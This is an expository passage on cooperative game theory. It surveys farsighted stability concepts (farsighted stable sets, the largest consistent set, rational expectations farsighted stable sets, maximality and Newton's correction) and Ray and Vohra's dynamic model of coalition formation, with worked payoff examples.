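Greenberg's theory of social situations brings both solutions into one framework. A standard of behavior specifies, for every state, which outcomes people might accept if they were there. It is stable if it includes exactly the outcomes that no coalition rejects, given that the same standard will apply wherever the coalition moves. A coalition must therefore compare one outcome with all the outcomes that people might accept after its move. It can do so in two ways:

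- *Optimistic.* The coalition rejects the outcome if all its members prefer at least one of the outcomes that might follow.
- *Conservative.* The coalition rejects the outcome only if all its members prefer every outcome that might follow.

Chwe and Xue applied this framework to negotiations in which players either stay at a state or follow a farsighted objection away from it. Optimistic standards correspond to farsighted stable sets. The largest conservative standard corresponds to the largest consistent set, if players would accept some outcome at every state. The two solutions therefore describe the same negotiations and differ only in how the players treat uncertainty.

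Greenberg also applied the theory to repeated games in which coalitions can deviate. For these games, Ali and Liu (2026), in *On Conservative Stable Standard of Behavior and Perfect Coalitional Equilibrium*, study the conservative standards that Greenberg called nondiscriminating. They prove that the largest one contains exactly the paths of play that satisfy their own equilibrium concept, perfect coalitional equilibrium.

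### Judging whole paths

In *Coalitional stability under perfect foresight*, Xue (1998) argued that farsighted players must also ask whether anyone would leave the path that leads to the final outcome, which Harsanyi and Chwe had both overlooked. In the first four-state example, the largest consistent set rightly keeps a, but Chwe's approach still counts c as an outcome that might follow from a, even though player 2 would never choose it.

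Xue therefore applied standards of behavior to whole paths. A standard lists the paths that players might follow from each state. A coalition rejects a path if, at some state along it, the coalition can make a different move and prefers what would follow. As before, it may judge what would follow optimistically or conservatively.

This gives the right answer in both four-state examples. When d gives player 2 more than c, player 2 rejects the path from b to c. Only the path to d remains, so player 1 compares d with a and stays at a. When c gives player 2 more, only the path to c remains, and player 1 leaves a. Whether player 1 hopes for the best or fears the worst makes no difference, because only one path from b remains in each example.

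Paths also matter in a game tree, where players take turns until they reach an end point. The farsighted stable set and the largest consistent set both include every end point, however foolish the choices that lead there. Xue's conservative standard accepts exactly the subgame-perfect equilibrium paths, provided it accepts at least one path from every point in the tree. On these paths, every player makes the best choice given what will follow.

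Bhattacharya and Ziad (2003), in *On Conservative Stable Standard of Behaviour in Situations with Perfect Foresight*, prove that when the players can keep moving from any state to any other, one stable conservative standard accepts every path and so rules nothing out. A coalition that acts to avoid an outcome can never be sure of gaining, because the players might later return to that outcome. The coordination game is an example, because the players can change their choices indefinitely.

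Bhattacharya and Ziad also tried allowing only paths on which every coalition that moves prefers the final outcome to the one it leaves. In one voting game with seven players and six outcomes, the largest consistent set contains four outcomes, but a conservative standard for paths still keeps all six.

### When two players each want to move first

A different problem arises when no path from a state survives. Ray and Vohra illustrate it with three players and six states:

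| State | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 | Player 1 to b |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | Players 2 and 3 together to c or d |
| c | 10 | 5 | 5 | None |
| d | 0 | 1 | 1 | Player 2 to e, or player 3 to f |
| e | 0 | 20 | 10 | None |
| f | 0 | 10 | 20 | None |

At d, players 2 and 3 each get 20 by moving first and 10 if the other moves first, so neither accepts staying at d. Player 3 rejects the path from d to e because player 3 could move to f instead, and player 2 rejects the path to f because player 2 could move to e, so no acceptable path from d remains.

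Xue's theory then makes no prediction at d, so a move from b to d doesn't count as an improvement on c. The theory therefore allows the path from a through b to c, which would give player 1 a payoff of 10. But players 2 and 3 get only 5 at c, and each would get at least 10 once one of them had moved on from d, so they should move together from b to d. Player 1 would then end with 0, so player 1 should stay at a.

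Xue had noticed the same difficulty in a smaller game. Two players begin with −1 each and can move together to a state where each has 0. From there, player 1 can move to (2, 1) and player 2 can move to (1, 2). Each rejects the other's move, so the theory rules out every path from the second state. It therefore predicts that the players will stay at −1, although every state they could reach by leaving is better for both.

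In Ray and Vohra's example, a rule about who moves first solves the problem. Suppose players 2 and 3 are equally likely to get the first chance to move at d. Each can then expect (20 + 10)/2 = 15 from going there, compared with 5 at c, so they will move from b to d. Player 1, foreseeing this, will stay at a. A rule that always let player 2 go first would have the same effect, since the payoffs of 20 and 10 are both more than 5. Ray and Vohra call such a rule a protocol and include it in a model in which coalitions form and dissolve over time.

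## What if a later coalition has a better move?

Many negotiations have no protocol, and any group can make a proposal at any time. When a model does assume a protocol, its predictions can change a great deal with the order of moves. Without one, each coalition in a farsighted objection's chain of moves must gain by its move, but it may have another move that its members would like even better. A coalition outside the chain may also step in and lead the players to a different outcome.

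Maximality is the requirement that rules out such better moves. Vohra and Ray distinguish three grades of it, according to whose alternatives count. Suppose the players expect coalition S to move next:

- *Maximality.* S has no other move that all its members would prefer, given where each move finally leads.
- *Strong maximality.* No coalition that shares a member with S has such a move.
- *Absolute maximality.* No coalition at all has such a move.

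The second grade rests on S needing the consent of all its members. Any one of them can refuse and act with other people instead. The third grade also allows complete outsiders to act before S does.

An example from Dutta and Vohra shows the difference between maximality and strong maximality. Any two of three players can move together from a starting state, and each pair reaches a different final state. Whichever pair is expected to move, one of its members would do better by moving with the third player, who would also gain. No pair's move is therefore strongly maximal, though each is maximal because the pair has no other move. If single players make the three moves instead, all three moves are strongly maximal because the one-player coalitions share no members. The moves are still not absolutely maximal if, whoever moves, another player would rather have moved first. Xue's theory allowed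 any coalition to interfere, which is why it made no prediction in the six-state example.

### One expectation for everyone

Dutta and Vohra found a second fault in farsighted objections, this one about beliefs. Suppose player 1 can move from state a to state c, and player 2 can move from state b to c. At c, player 3 can choose between two final states, d and e, and likes them equally. Player 1 would leave a only to reach e, and player 2 would leave b only to reach d.

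The farsighted stable set consists of d and e. It excludes a because player 3 might choose e, and it excludes b because player 3 might choose d, but player 3 cannot choose both. If everyone expects d, player 1 should stay at a and player 2 should leave b. If everyone expects e, player 1 should leave a and player 2 should stay at b. The largest consistent set makes the opposite mistake of keeping both a and b.

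Dutta and Vohra deal with both faults by giving all the players a single shared expectation, an idea they adapt from Jordan's work on pillage games. For each state x, the expectation specifies the next state, f(x), and the coalition that will bring it about, S(x). If nobody will move, f(x) = x, and x is stationary. From any state x, following the expectation must eventually lead to a stationary state, written f\*(x).

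A rational expectations farsighted stable set, or REFS, is the set of all stationary states of an expectation that meets three conditions:

- *No profitable departure.* If x is stationary and coalition T can move from x to y, at least one member of T gets no more at f\*(y) than at x.
- *Profitable moves elsewhere.* From every other state, the expected moves form a farsighted objection.
- *Maximality.* S(x) cannot move to any state y such that all its members prefer f\*(y) to f\*(x).

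For a strong REFS, the third condition is strong maximality. The first condition is weaker than the internal stability of a farsighted stable set, because a stationary state only has to withstand the chains that the players expect. The second is stronger than external stability, because all the chains back into the set must follow the same expectation.

In the four-state examples, player 2 now chooses whichever final state is better for player 2, and player 1 leaves or stays accordingly. Strong maximality matters when a coalition's plan depends on a member who could do better alone. Suppose player 1 can move from a to b. At b, the two players can move together to d, or player 2 can move alone to c. Player 1 prefers d to a but does not prefer c to a, while player 2 likes c best. Under a REFS, the players may expect the joint move to d, because it is the pair's only move, so player 1 leaves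 a. Under a strong REFS, player 2 would move alone to c instead, and player 1 foresees this and stays at a.

None of this changes the predictions of a farsighted stable set in which all states have the same payoffs. Dutta and Vohra prove that every such set is a strong REFS, and that a REFS with only one payoff division is a farsighted stable set. They construct the expectation by sending each state outside the set to a state one move closer to the set. Nobody can improve on the expected move because every route ends with the same payoffs. Any characteristic function game whose core has an interior therefore has a strong REFS.

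A REFS does not always exist, and neither does a strong REFS. The roommate example has no REFS, and the example with three competing pairs has a REFS but no strong one.

### The veto game with a shared expectation

In the veto game, whether the buyers withdraw depends on the division that all the players expect to follow. Each farsighted stable set fixes the payoff of player 1, the seller, and lets the two buyers split the rest in any way. Suppose the seller's fixed payoff is 0.5 and the current division is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The players can reach the set only if the buyers withdraw together, which leaves everyone with nothing, and all three then agree on a division in the set. Player 2 will withdraw only if they expect to get more than 0.3 from that division.

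From (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), player 3 also needs more than 0.3. But the buyers have only 0.5 to share, so no single division can satisfy both demands. The players would have to expect one agreement when they come from the first division and another when they come from the second, even though they negotiate from the same state in both cases. A REFS does not allow this, so none of these farsighted stable sets is a REFS.

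Dutta and Vohra construct a strong REFS with three states instead. In one version, all three players agree on (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), or the seller deals with just one buyer, at (0.75, 0.25, 0) or (0.75, 0, 0.25). The main expectations behind it are:

- If everyone has nothing, all three agree on (0.5, 0.25, 0.25).
- If the seller has more than 0.75, the buyers withdraw together, and each expects to end with 0.25.
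- If the seller has less than 0.75 and a buyer has less than 0.25, those two form a pair and take 0.75 and 0.25. If both buyers qualify, player 2 gets the deal.
- If the seller has less than 0.5 and each buyer has at least 0.25, the seller withdraws and expects to end with 0.5.

This set is not a farsighted stable set because there is a farsighted objection from one of its outcomes to another. At (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), the seller could withdraw and then form a pair with player 2 at (0.75, 0.25, 0). This objection doesn't destabilize the set because, once the seller has withdrawn, everyone expects all three players to return to (0.5, 0.25, 0.25).

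The prediction is narrower than before in one respect, since it now contains three states instead of a continuum of possible splits. But 0.5 was arbitrary. The seller's share when all three agree can be any number between 0 and 1, as long as the buyers divide the remainder equally and the seller takes one buyer's portion when the other is left out.

Dutta and Vohra prove that a strong REFS exists in nearly all simple games with a veto player. They leave open the case where some winning coalition of three needs all its members to win and includes exactly one veto player. For games without veto players, they show that the main simple solutions of constant-sum games are also strong REFSs. In the majority game, for example, anyone who moves to one of the three equal splits gets 0.5, and neither of the other two offers more.

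### Why raiders may leave an equal division alone

In pillage games, where wealth is power, Jordan showed that the ordinary stable set is also farsightedly stable if bystanders act on the final outcome they expect. Dutta and Vohra instead let a coalition raid whenever it has more wealth than the people who lose at that step, while bystanders keep their wealth and stay out of the fight.

Suppose three players hold 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 of the wealth. Player 1 can take everything from player 2 while player 3 stays neutral, then use the resulting 0.75 to take player 3's 0.25. The original division belongs to the ordinary stable set, but no farsighted stable set contains it. When bystanders stay neutral, the only farsighted stable set is the core, which consists of the divisions where one player owns everything or two players own half each.

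With four people, the core is a REFS, but the only strong REFS also includes the equal division, in which everyone has 0.25. The difference depends on whether two raiders can trust each other. Players 1 and 2 could take player 4's wealth and share it, giving (0.375, 0.375, 0.25, 0). They could then take player 3's wealth and finish with 0.5 each. A REFS allows this plan because the pair has no better joint move.

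But at (0.375, 0.375, 0.25, 0), player 1 could rob player 3 alone. Player 1 would then have 0.625 to player 2's 0.375 and could take everything. Player 2 could equally rob player 3 first and then take everything from player 1. Strong maximality requires the players to expect one of them to do this, so the one who would lose refuses to join the first raid. Three players cannot safely rob the fourth either, since at least one of the three would be robbed next. So nobody attacks the equal division, even though it is not in the core if bystanders are neutral and raiders look only at their immediate gain. For any number of people, the divisions in which 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on of them split everything equally form a strong REFS.

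Dutta and Vohra also apply the two solutions to a model of political power by Acemoglu and colleagues. Part of a ruling group can expel the rest if it has more than half of the group's total power. In Dutta and Vohra's example, four players have powers of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and members of the ruling group share a prize of 1 in proportion to their power.

| Ruling group | Total power | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
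|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 18 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 16 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 12 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 |

A ruling pair never lasts, because the stronger member expels the weaker. Two members of a ruling group of three would like to expel the third, but the weaker of the two knows that she would be expelled next. This protects each of the three-player groups in the table. Players 1, 2 and 4 are not safe together, because player 4 has more power than the other two combined. When all four players rule, those in a REFS may expect any of the three stable groups to take over. A strong REFS selects players 1, 2 and 3, who all do better together than in either of the other two groups, and leaves player 4, the strongest, with nothing. Acemoglu and colleagues' own theory predicts the same outcome.

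### Expectations with a memory

The shared expectation in a REFS depends only on the current state, not on how the players reached it. But people often care about that history. For example, they may avoid someone who has broken an agreement, even if the available payoffs are the same as before.

Vartiainen (2011) showed in *Dynamic coalitional equilibrium* that memory can solve the roommate problem. In the version with payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, suppose persons 1 and 3 share a room in an arrangement everyone regards as settled. Persons 1 and 2 would both gain immediately by forming a pair. But under the rule, an arrangement reached by breaking a settled one is temporary, and the next one is settled. So if persons 1 and 2 paired up, persons 2 and 3 would then form a pair and stay together. Person 1's payoff would rise from 1 to 2 and then fall to 0, so person 1 refuses to leave person 3.

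Persons 2 and 3 have good reason to carry out their part, since each does better in a pair with the other than under the temporary arrangement. The same rule protects each of the three possible pairs. The rule needs memory of past moves because the pair of persons 1 and 2 may be settled or temporary, depending on how it formed.

Vartiainen proved that every game with finitely many states has a process of this kind, in which negotiation always ends and no coalition can gain by departing from the process once. He required only that each coalition that moves finish at least as well off as it was in the state it leaves. The outcomes that can last under such a process all belong to Chwe's largest consistent set. Vartiainen's solution may be smaller than that set because he tests every step on the way to the final outcome, while Chwe tests only the outcome itself. In one of Vartiainen's examples,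 every such process leads only to inefficient outcomes.

Dutta and Vartiainen (2020), in *Coalition formation and history dependence*, added history dependence to the REFS framework, in which every mover must gain strictly. They proved that stable outcomes exist in every finite game and in every game with transferable utility, including those where a coalition's worth depends on how outsiders group themselves. The result for transferable utility holds even under strong maximality. Their stable outcomes, like Vartiainen's, always belong to the largest consistent set.

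The theory behind these existence results may rule out very little. Ray and Vohra point out that in games where merging always creates extra worth, Dutta and Vartiainen's stable outcomes include every feasible division that gives each player something. This happens because a state counts as stable if it lasts after some histories, even if the players would leave it after others. Ray and Vohra prefer to require that a stable state last however the players reached it.

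Mert Kimya's equilibrium coalitional behavior also has all players share a single expectation, but it applies directly to game trees and, as Dutta and Vohra note, does not require every coalition on the expected path to do strictly better. Francis Bloch and Anne van den Nouweland instead let players hold different beliefs about future moves. In the five-state example, if player 1 expects player 3 to choose d while player 2 expects e, both stay where they are. Dutta and Vohra would call these beliefs inconsistent, but players 1 and 2 have no reason in the example to expect one choice over the other, and neither will find out what player 3 would choose as long as both stay.

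### Which farsighted stable sets pass the strictest test?

Dutta and Vartiainen looked for any outcomes that a process with memory could support. Vohra and Ray (2019) started from a farsighted stable set and asked whether such a process could support it under absolute maximality. After any history, the process must reach a state in the set and stay there. If it starts outside the set, it must follow a farsighted objection. After any history, a coalition that moves must finish no worse off than before its move, and no coalition, whether or not it is the one moving, may have a better move.

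Checking every possible history would be a lot of work. Their main theorem replaces this task with two properties that one can check by looking at the set alone:

- *Property A.* Suppose states a and b are in the set and player j gets more at b than at a. The set must then contain a state that gives j no more than a does and gives everyone else at least as much as b does.
- *Property B.* If a and b are in the set, no coalition that exists at b gives all its members more than they get at a.

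Property A makes it possible to discipline one player without hurting anyone else. Suppose the players are on their way to a, but coalition T makes a different move in the hope of reaching b, which all its members prefer. Property B implies that T's members cannot secure their payoffs at b with this move alone and must take part in further moves to get there. The process then moves instead to the state that Property A provides for a suitable member of T, player j. The other players get at least what they would have had at b, so they are willing to go along. Player j gains nothing compared with a and so has no reason to join T's move. This requires the players to remember who departed from the plan.

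A farsighted stable set with a single payoff division satisfies both properties, since nobody gets more at one of its states than at another. The larger sets in the veto game satisfy them too. If player 2 tries to get a better split, the set contains another split that gives player 2 less and the other buyer more, while the seller's payoff stays the same. A shared expectation without memory cannot support these sets, but they pass the strictest test when memory is allowed.

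Dutta and Vohra's three-state set for the same game fails this test. Ray and Vohra show why with a division close to one of its states, such as (0.74, 0.23, 0.03). The players expect the seller and player 2 to form a pair at (0.75, 0.25, 0). Player 3 does not belong to that pair, so strong maximality places no condition on what player 3 might do. But suppose player 3 leaves first and the other two split player 3's 0.03 equally. The seller then has 0.755, more than 0.75, so the buyers withdraw and all three agree on (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). By leaving first, player 3 gets 0.25 instead of nothing.

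Property A fails in the four-player game where player 4 can win with any one of the others, and players 1, 2 and 3 can also win together. Its main simple solution gives 1/3 each to players 1, 2 and 3, or 2/3 to player 4 and 1/3 to a single partner. Player 3 prefers the three-way split to an outcome where player 4 wins with player 1. Disciplining player 3 would require a state in the set that gives player 3 nothing and players 1 and 2 at least 1/3 each, but there is none.

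Vohra and Ray show how player 3 can exploit this. At (0, 0, 0.36, 0.64), the only way into the set is for player 4 to form a pair with player 1 or player 2, which leaves player 3 with nothing. If player 3 leaves first and the others share the 0.36 equally, player 4 has 0.76 and no longer wants a deal for 2/3. Players 1, 2 and 3 then form a coalition and get 1/3 each. The main simple solution is therefore not absolutely maximal, although it is strongly maximal. The game's farsighted stable set that always gives 0.1 to player 4 is absolutely maximal. Absolute maximality can thus help to choose between farsighted stable sets when the original definition allows more than one.

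Every farsighted stable set of a simple game has Property B. If a winning coalition did better at b than at a, its members could withdraw from a, leave everyone with nothing and then move to b, which internal stability forbids. In other games the property can fail, and Vohra and Ray give a six-player example where each coalition divides its earnings in one fixed way. Players 1, 3 and 5 are in a coalition and get 1, 2 and 1, while the others get nothing. Player 1 can leave to pair with player 2, or player 5 can leave to pair with player 4. Each member of the new pair would get 3, and either move leads to a stable state.

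| State | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Player 5 | Player 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players 1, 3 and 5 together | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Players 1 and 2 form a pair | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Players 4 and 5 form a pair | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If everyone expects players 1 and 2 to move, players 4 and 5 would rather move first, and vice versa. No process can satisfy both pairs, so the set fails absolute maximality. It passes the weakest test, which ignores interference from a separate pair. In their 2018 draft, Vohra and Ray show that Property A alone guarantees ordinary maximality, and that in simple games neither property is needed. They also give a five-player example that lacks both properties but still passes the strictest test, so the two properties are sufficient but not necessary.

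### A gap in the proof

The economist Jonathan Newton found an error in the proof of the main theorem. His *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set Revisited* (2020) gives a counterexample to the proof's first lemma. In the 2018 draft, the lemma is that the players can always replace a farsighted objection with a simpler chain between the same two states, in which each player who moves does so at most twice, first to stand alone and then to join in the final move. The proof uses this chain to find a member of the deviating coalition who still has a move to make and can therefore be disciplined.

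The difficulty is that coalitional sovereignty does not settle what the remaining members of a coalition get when someone leaves. In the original chain, player 1 might leave players 2 and 3 to join player 4, while in the simpler chain player 1 first stands alone. If the payoffs to players 2 and 3 could depend on where player 1 went, player 2 might be willing to make the next move in the original chain but not in the simpler one.

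Newton's extra condition rules this out. When some members leave a coalition, what happens to the rest may depend only on their old coalition and which of its members left. This excludes any effect of how outsiders were grouped, what they earned, which of them joined the move, or what anyone else does afterwards. Ray and Vohra's default function meets this condition because it depends only on what the remaining players had before.

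Newton (2021) concludes in *Corrigendum to “Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set”*, published in *Econometrica*, that the lemma is false as stated but holds under alternative conditions that fit the idea of coalitional sovereignty. The Econometric Society lists the note among its *Online Comments* and lists no separate reply from Ray and Vohra.

The error does not affect some of the results. Dutta and Vohra's proof for sets with a single payoff division does not use the lemma. The 2018 draft also has a separate argument for simple games that does not use it, and this argument covers the larger sets in the veto game. The theorem needs Newton's repair for other games, where a farsighted stable set has several payoff divisions and the people left behind might fare differently depending on where the others went.

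## What changes when coalitions form and dissolve in real time?

In the solutions described so far, the moves in a chain have an order but take no time, and the players care only about the final state. The central proposal of Ray and Vohra's survey is a model in which every move happens on a particular date, and players collect payoffs from each state for as long as it lasts.

The model covers two traditions. In the blocking tradition, which includes the core and the stable set, a whole coalition moves together. In the bargaining tradition, one person makes a proposal, which others accept or reject. Ray had already combined the two in his 2007 book. He treated agreements as binding once reached, and the negotiations before them as a contest in which everyone pursues their own interests.

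### The parts of the model

The dates are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on without end. Four things happen at each date:

1. A protocol, which may be random, determines which coalition S is active and which outsiders it may ask to be partners.
2. S either keeps the current state or proposes a new one. S and the partners it asks must together have the power to make the change, according to the effectivity rule.
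3. The partners answer in an order that the protocol also determines. If anyone refuses, the state stays as it is.
4. Every player receives their payoff from the resulting state.

A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the players care about later dates. If the states from date t onward are xₜ, xₜ₊₁, xₜ₊₂ and so on, their value to player i at date t is

uᵢ(xₜ) + δuᵢ(xₜ₊₁) + δ²uᵢ(xₜ₊₂) + …

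If chance plays a part, the value is the average of this sum over everything that might happen.

Foresight is now a matter of degree, measured by the discount factor δ. In the original three-state example, player 1 can stay at a and get 1 at every date, or move to b, get 0 once, and then get 10 at every date after player 2 moves to c. Moving is better if δ is above 0.1. As δ rises from near 0 to near 1, a player goes from looking only at the next state, as the core assumes, to caring almost entirely about the long run.

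In the blocking tradition, active coalitions have no partners, while in bargaining the active coalition is always one person. Ray and Vohra note that nobody had explored the cases in between, where a coalition of several people recruits others.

The model can also distinguish permanent agreements from renegotiable ones. If agreements are permanent, a state can record who has committed to one, and the protocol then leaves those people out. If the signatories may renegotiate, the effectivity rule can require their consent to any change. The protocol may also depend on past events, as in some bargaining models, where whoever rejects an offer makes the next one.

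### Two tests for every move

An equilibrium process is a pattern of moves in which, whatever has happened before, each active coalition makes a move that passes two tests:

- *The move is profitable.* No member of the active coalition would be better off keeping the current state for now, and no partner would be better off refusing.
- *The coalition has no better profitable move.* No other profitable move would give every member of the active coalition a higher value.

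The second test is the weakest grade of maximality, applied to payoffs over time. Both tests use the values that the process produces, so all players have the same expectations about what will follow. Together they give the right answer in both four-state examples. Ray and Vohra rely on existence results for particular cases and do not prove that an equilibrium process exists in general.

### Konishi and Ray's model without a protocol

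The two tests come from Konishi and Ray's earlier model in *Coalition formation as a dynamic process* (2003). They interpret a date as the period for which an agreement binds, after which people may write a new one. A process in their model specifies only the probability of moving from each state to every other, and this probability cannot depend on earlier events. The model has no protocol or partners. If some coalition has a move from which all its members would strictly gain, the state must change, though not necessarily through that coalition's move.

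Konishi and Ray prove that an equilibrium process exists whenever there are finitely many states, so one exists even in the roommate example, which has no farsighted stable set. With payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, the only equilibrium process in that example is an endless rotation in which each pair lasts for one date and each person gets 2, then 0, then 1. The model can handle cycles because players add up discounted payoffs from a cycle as they would from any other sequence. Vartiainen's lasting pairs are impossible here because moves cannot depend on the past.

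The rotation slows down if the middle payoff is higher. If it is 1.5 and δ is 0.9, each pair has a 1 in 18 chance of breaking up at each date. The person getting 1.5 is then indifferent between staying and joining the next pair.

The size of payoffs along the way can matter even to very patient players. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 4, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5. Suppose the players respond to a lone defection by both defecting at the next date and then returning to cooperation together. The defector gains 1 and then loses 3, so cooperation lasts if δ is at least 1/3. If a lone defector gets 8 instead of 5, the gain is 4 and the loss is still 3. Defecting then pays off no matter how patient the player is, and no equilibrium process stays at mutual cooperation. The farsighted stable set and the largest consistent set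 are the same in both cases, because they depend only on how each player ranks the states.

### Which states can last?

Konishi and Ray compare their processes with the core in games where outsiders cannot affect what a coalition secures. If a process involves no chance and always ends at the same state, that state must be in the core when the players are patient enough. Suppose instead that a coalition S had an objection to it. S could move and take its higher payoffs, and the players could return to the original state only if some member of S later joined a move away from those payoffs. A patient member would refuse, because the move would lead back to something worse.

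Conversely, Konishi and Ray construct such a process for every state that passes a slightly stricter test than the core's. The test is that no coalition can make one of its members better off without making another worse off. In their construction, coalitions break up and regroup much as they do in the later proof about separable divisions.

Foresight may lead to the core for reasons very different from the usual ones. In one example, three players get 2 each if they all stay together. Players 1 and 2 can get 3 each as a pair, while in a pair of players 2 and 3, player 2 gets 4 and player 3 gets 1. A player outside these coalitions gets nothing. The core contains only the state with players 2 and 3 as a pair. It excludes the three-player coalition because players 1 and 2 can both gain immediately by forming a pair. But a farsighted player 1 would refuse, knowing that player 2 would soon leave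 for player 3. In Konishi and Ray's process, player 2 leaves the three-player coalition without a partner, gets nothing for one date, and then gets 4 with player 3. Leaving is worthwhile for player 2 if the discount factor δ is above 1/2.

When a process can end at more than one state, some of those states may be outside the core. Another of Konishi and Ray's examples has four players and includes these states:

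| State | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 with 3, and 2 with 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 with 4, others alone | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2, 3 and 4 together, 1 alone | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| All separate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The core contains only the state in which players 1 and 4 form a pair and the others are alone. But if δ is at least 3/4, there is an equilibrium process in which player 1 leaves this pair, receives a payoff of 1 for one period, and then receives 4 when all four players form a single coalition.

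The process can instead settle on the grand coalition of all four players or on two pairs. Players 2, 3 and 4 could all gain immediately by leaving player 1 out of the grand coalition. But players 1 and 3 would then form a pair, and player 2 would end with a payoff of 2 instead of 3, so player 2 refuses to leave. Players 1 and 2 prefer the grand coalition to the two pairs, but they cannot form it without players 3 and 4, who prefer the pairs.

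If the players are patient enough and the process involves no chance or cycles, every state where the process comes to rest belongs to Chwe's largest consistent set. That set may also contain states that cannot last in any equilibrium process. Suppose three players get 2 each, and either players 1 and 2 together or player 3 alone can break up this arrangement. Everyone then gets 0 until the next move, which leads to payoffs of (6, 6, 0) or (1, 0, 6). The largest consistent set keeps the original arrangement because players 1 and 2 fear ending up at (1, 0, 6), while player 3 fears (6, 6, 0).

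In an equilibrium process, all three players must assign the same probability, p, to (6, 6, 0). If they are patient, players 1 and 2 both gain by breaking up the arrangement when p is above 1/3, and player 3 gains when p is below 2/3. At least one of these conditions always holds, so the original arrangement cannot last.

### What the protocol adds

Without a protocol, players may leave a good state because each fears that someone else will leave first. In another of Konishi and Ray's examples, two players get 1 each if both choose the first of two actions and 0 each if both choose the second. If only one has switched to the second, that player gets −1 and the other gets −5.

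Suppose both players have chosen the first action, but they expect one of them, with equal probability, to switch at the next date and the other to follow. A player who waits gets 1 now and an average of −3 at the next date, for a value of 1 − 3δ. Switching immediately gives −1. If δ is at least 2/3, each player is willing to switch, and they end up with 0 each. They do not return to the first action, because they expect the same thing to happen again.

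In their survey, Ray and Vohra suggest a protocol that gives each coalition only one chance to move at a given state, so a coalition that declines cannot move again until the state changes. If the players are getting 1 each and only one of them still has a chance to switch, that player declines, because doing so keeps the payoff at 1 forever, and 1 is the best payoff in the game. The other player can foresee this and declines too. If they start with 0 each, they can safely move together to the first action when the pair gets its turn.

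Some coordination problems remain even with a protocol. In an example with four states, two players get (2, 0) at a, (6, 1) at b, (0, 2) at c and (1, 6) at d. Together they can move from a to b and from c to d. Player 2 alone can move from b to c, and player 1 alone can move from d to a. If the players are patient, cycling through all four states is an equilibrium process and gives each an average of about 2.25.

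But Konishi and Ray show that staying at a or c can also be an equilibrium. At a, player 1 refuses to move to b, because a payoff of 6 would be followed by 0 at c forever. At c, player 2 refuses to move to d for the same reason. Both would gain from a plan to move at a and again at c, but the tests check only one move at a time. That is enough to find any worthwhile plan for a single player, but not for a coalition, because each move may need the consent of someone who gains only from the whole plan. Ray and Vohra acknowledge that their model has the same limitation.

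### When coalitions can only split

The survey's strongest result on the core concerns games where coalitions can only split and do not affect what others can secure. In these games, the states where an equilibrium process comes to rest are exactly the core states. This is true of every equilibrium process, whatever the discount factor, under these conditions:

- Any part of a coalition can leave, on the same terms as in the earlier result about the farsighted core.
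- Merging never reduces what coalitions can secure, and a coalition that can secure two payoff combinations can also secure any mixture of them. The requirement about mixtures always holds with transferable utility.
- The protocol gives each group that could leave one chance to do so at each state.
- A coalition changes the state only if every member strictly gains.

To see why a core state lasts, suppose coalition T is the last to get a chance to leave it. If T declines, its members keep their current payoffs forever. If T leaves, it may split further, but its members will never join outsiders. T could therefore secure its members' later payoffs by staying together, since merging does not reduce what they can secure. It could also secure a weighted average of those payoffs over time. If leaving made every member better off, T would have an ordinary objection to the core state based on that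 average, but no coalition has an ordinary objection to a core state.

A state outside the core cannot last. If T is a smallest group with an objection to such a state, then no group inside T objects in turn, as in the earlier proof. By the first half of this proof, nobody will then break away from T, and outsiders cannot change T's payoffs. T can therefore keep its gain forever and will leave when it gets the chance.

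As in the earlier result, the core and the recursive farsighted core therefore coincide when coalitions can only split, even if players receive payoffs over time. The order of moves may affect which core state the players reach, but it does not affect which states can last.

### Three players who could expel one another

The result about the core does not apply if some groups lack the power to leave or take over. One example is the 2008 model of political power by Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, described earlier, where expelling the others takes more than half of the ruling group's power. Ray and Vohra work through a case with three players, whose powers are 4, 5 and 6. The ruling group now shares its prize of 1 at every date:

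| Ruling group | Player 1 (power 4) | Player 2 (power 5) | Player 3 (power 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Any pair can expel the third player and gain immediately, so rule by all three is not in the core. But the stronger member of the pair would then expel the weaker, as before. If players 1 and 2 expelled player 3, player 1 would get 0.44 for one date and nothing afterward, instead of 0.27 at every date. Player 1 refuses if δ is above 0.4. The weaker member of each of the other pairs also refuses at that level of patience, so all three stay. Player 3 would most like to rule alone, but cannot expel both others at once with 6 of the 15 units of power.

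Ray and Vohra prove that if players are patient enough, the states that last in this model are exactly those in the recursive farsighted core. They add that when a ruling group is unstable, the first stable group in the protocol's order that has enough power replaces it. Acemoglu and colleagues predict that the stable group with the least total power will rule, and Ray and Vohra obtain this result by assuming that weaker groups move first.

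This argument leaves out the value of waiting. In the earlier example with powers of 2, 4, 6 and 8, suppose players 2, 3 and 4 get the first chance to take over, and players 1, 2 and 3 get the next. Player 2 would get 0.22 at each date in the first group and 0.33 in the second. Unless δ is below 1/6, player 2 does better by declining the first chance, so the first group's move fails the survey's test of profitability. The weaker group takes over even though its chance comes second. The protocol matters more if players are very impatient or if some groups never get a turn.

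### Can a definition without dates capture foresight?

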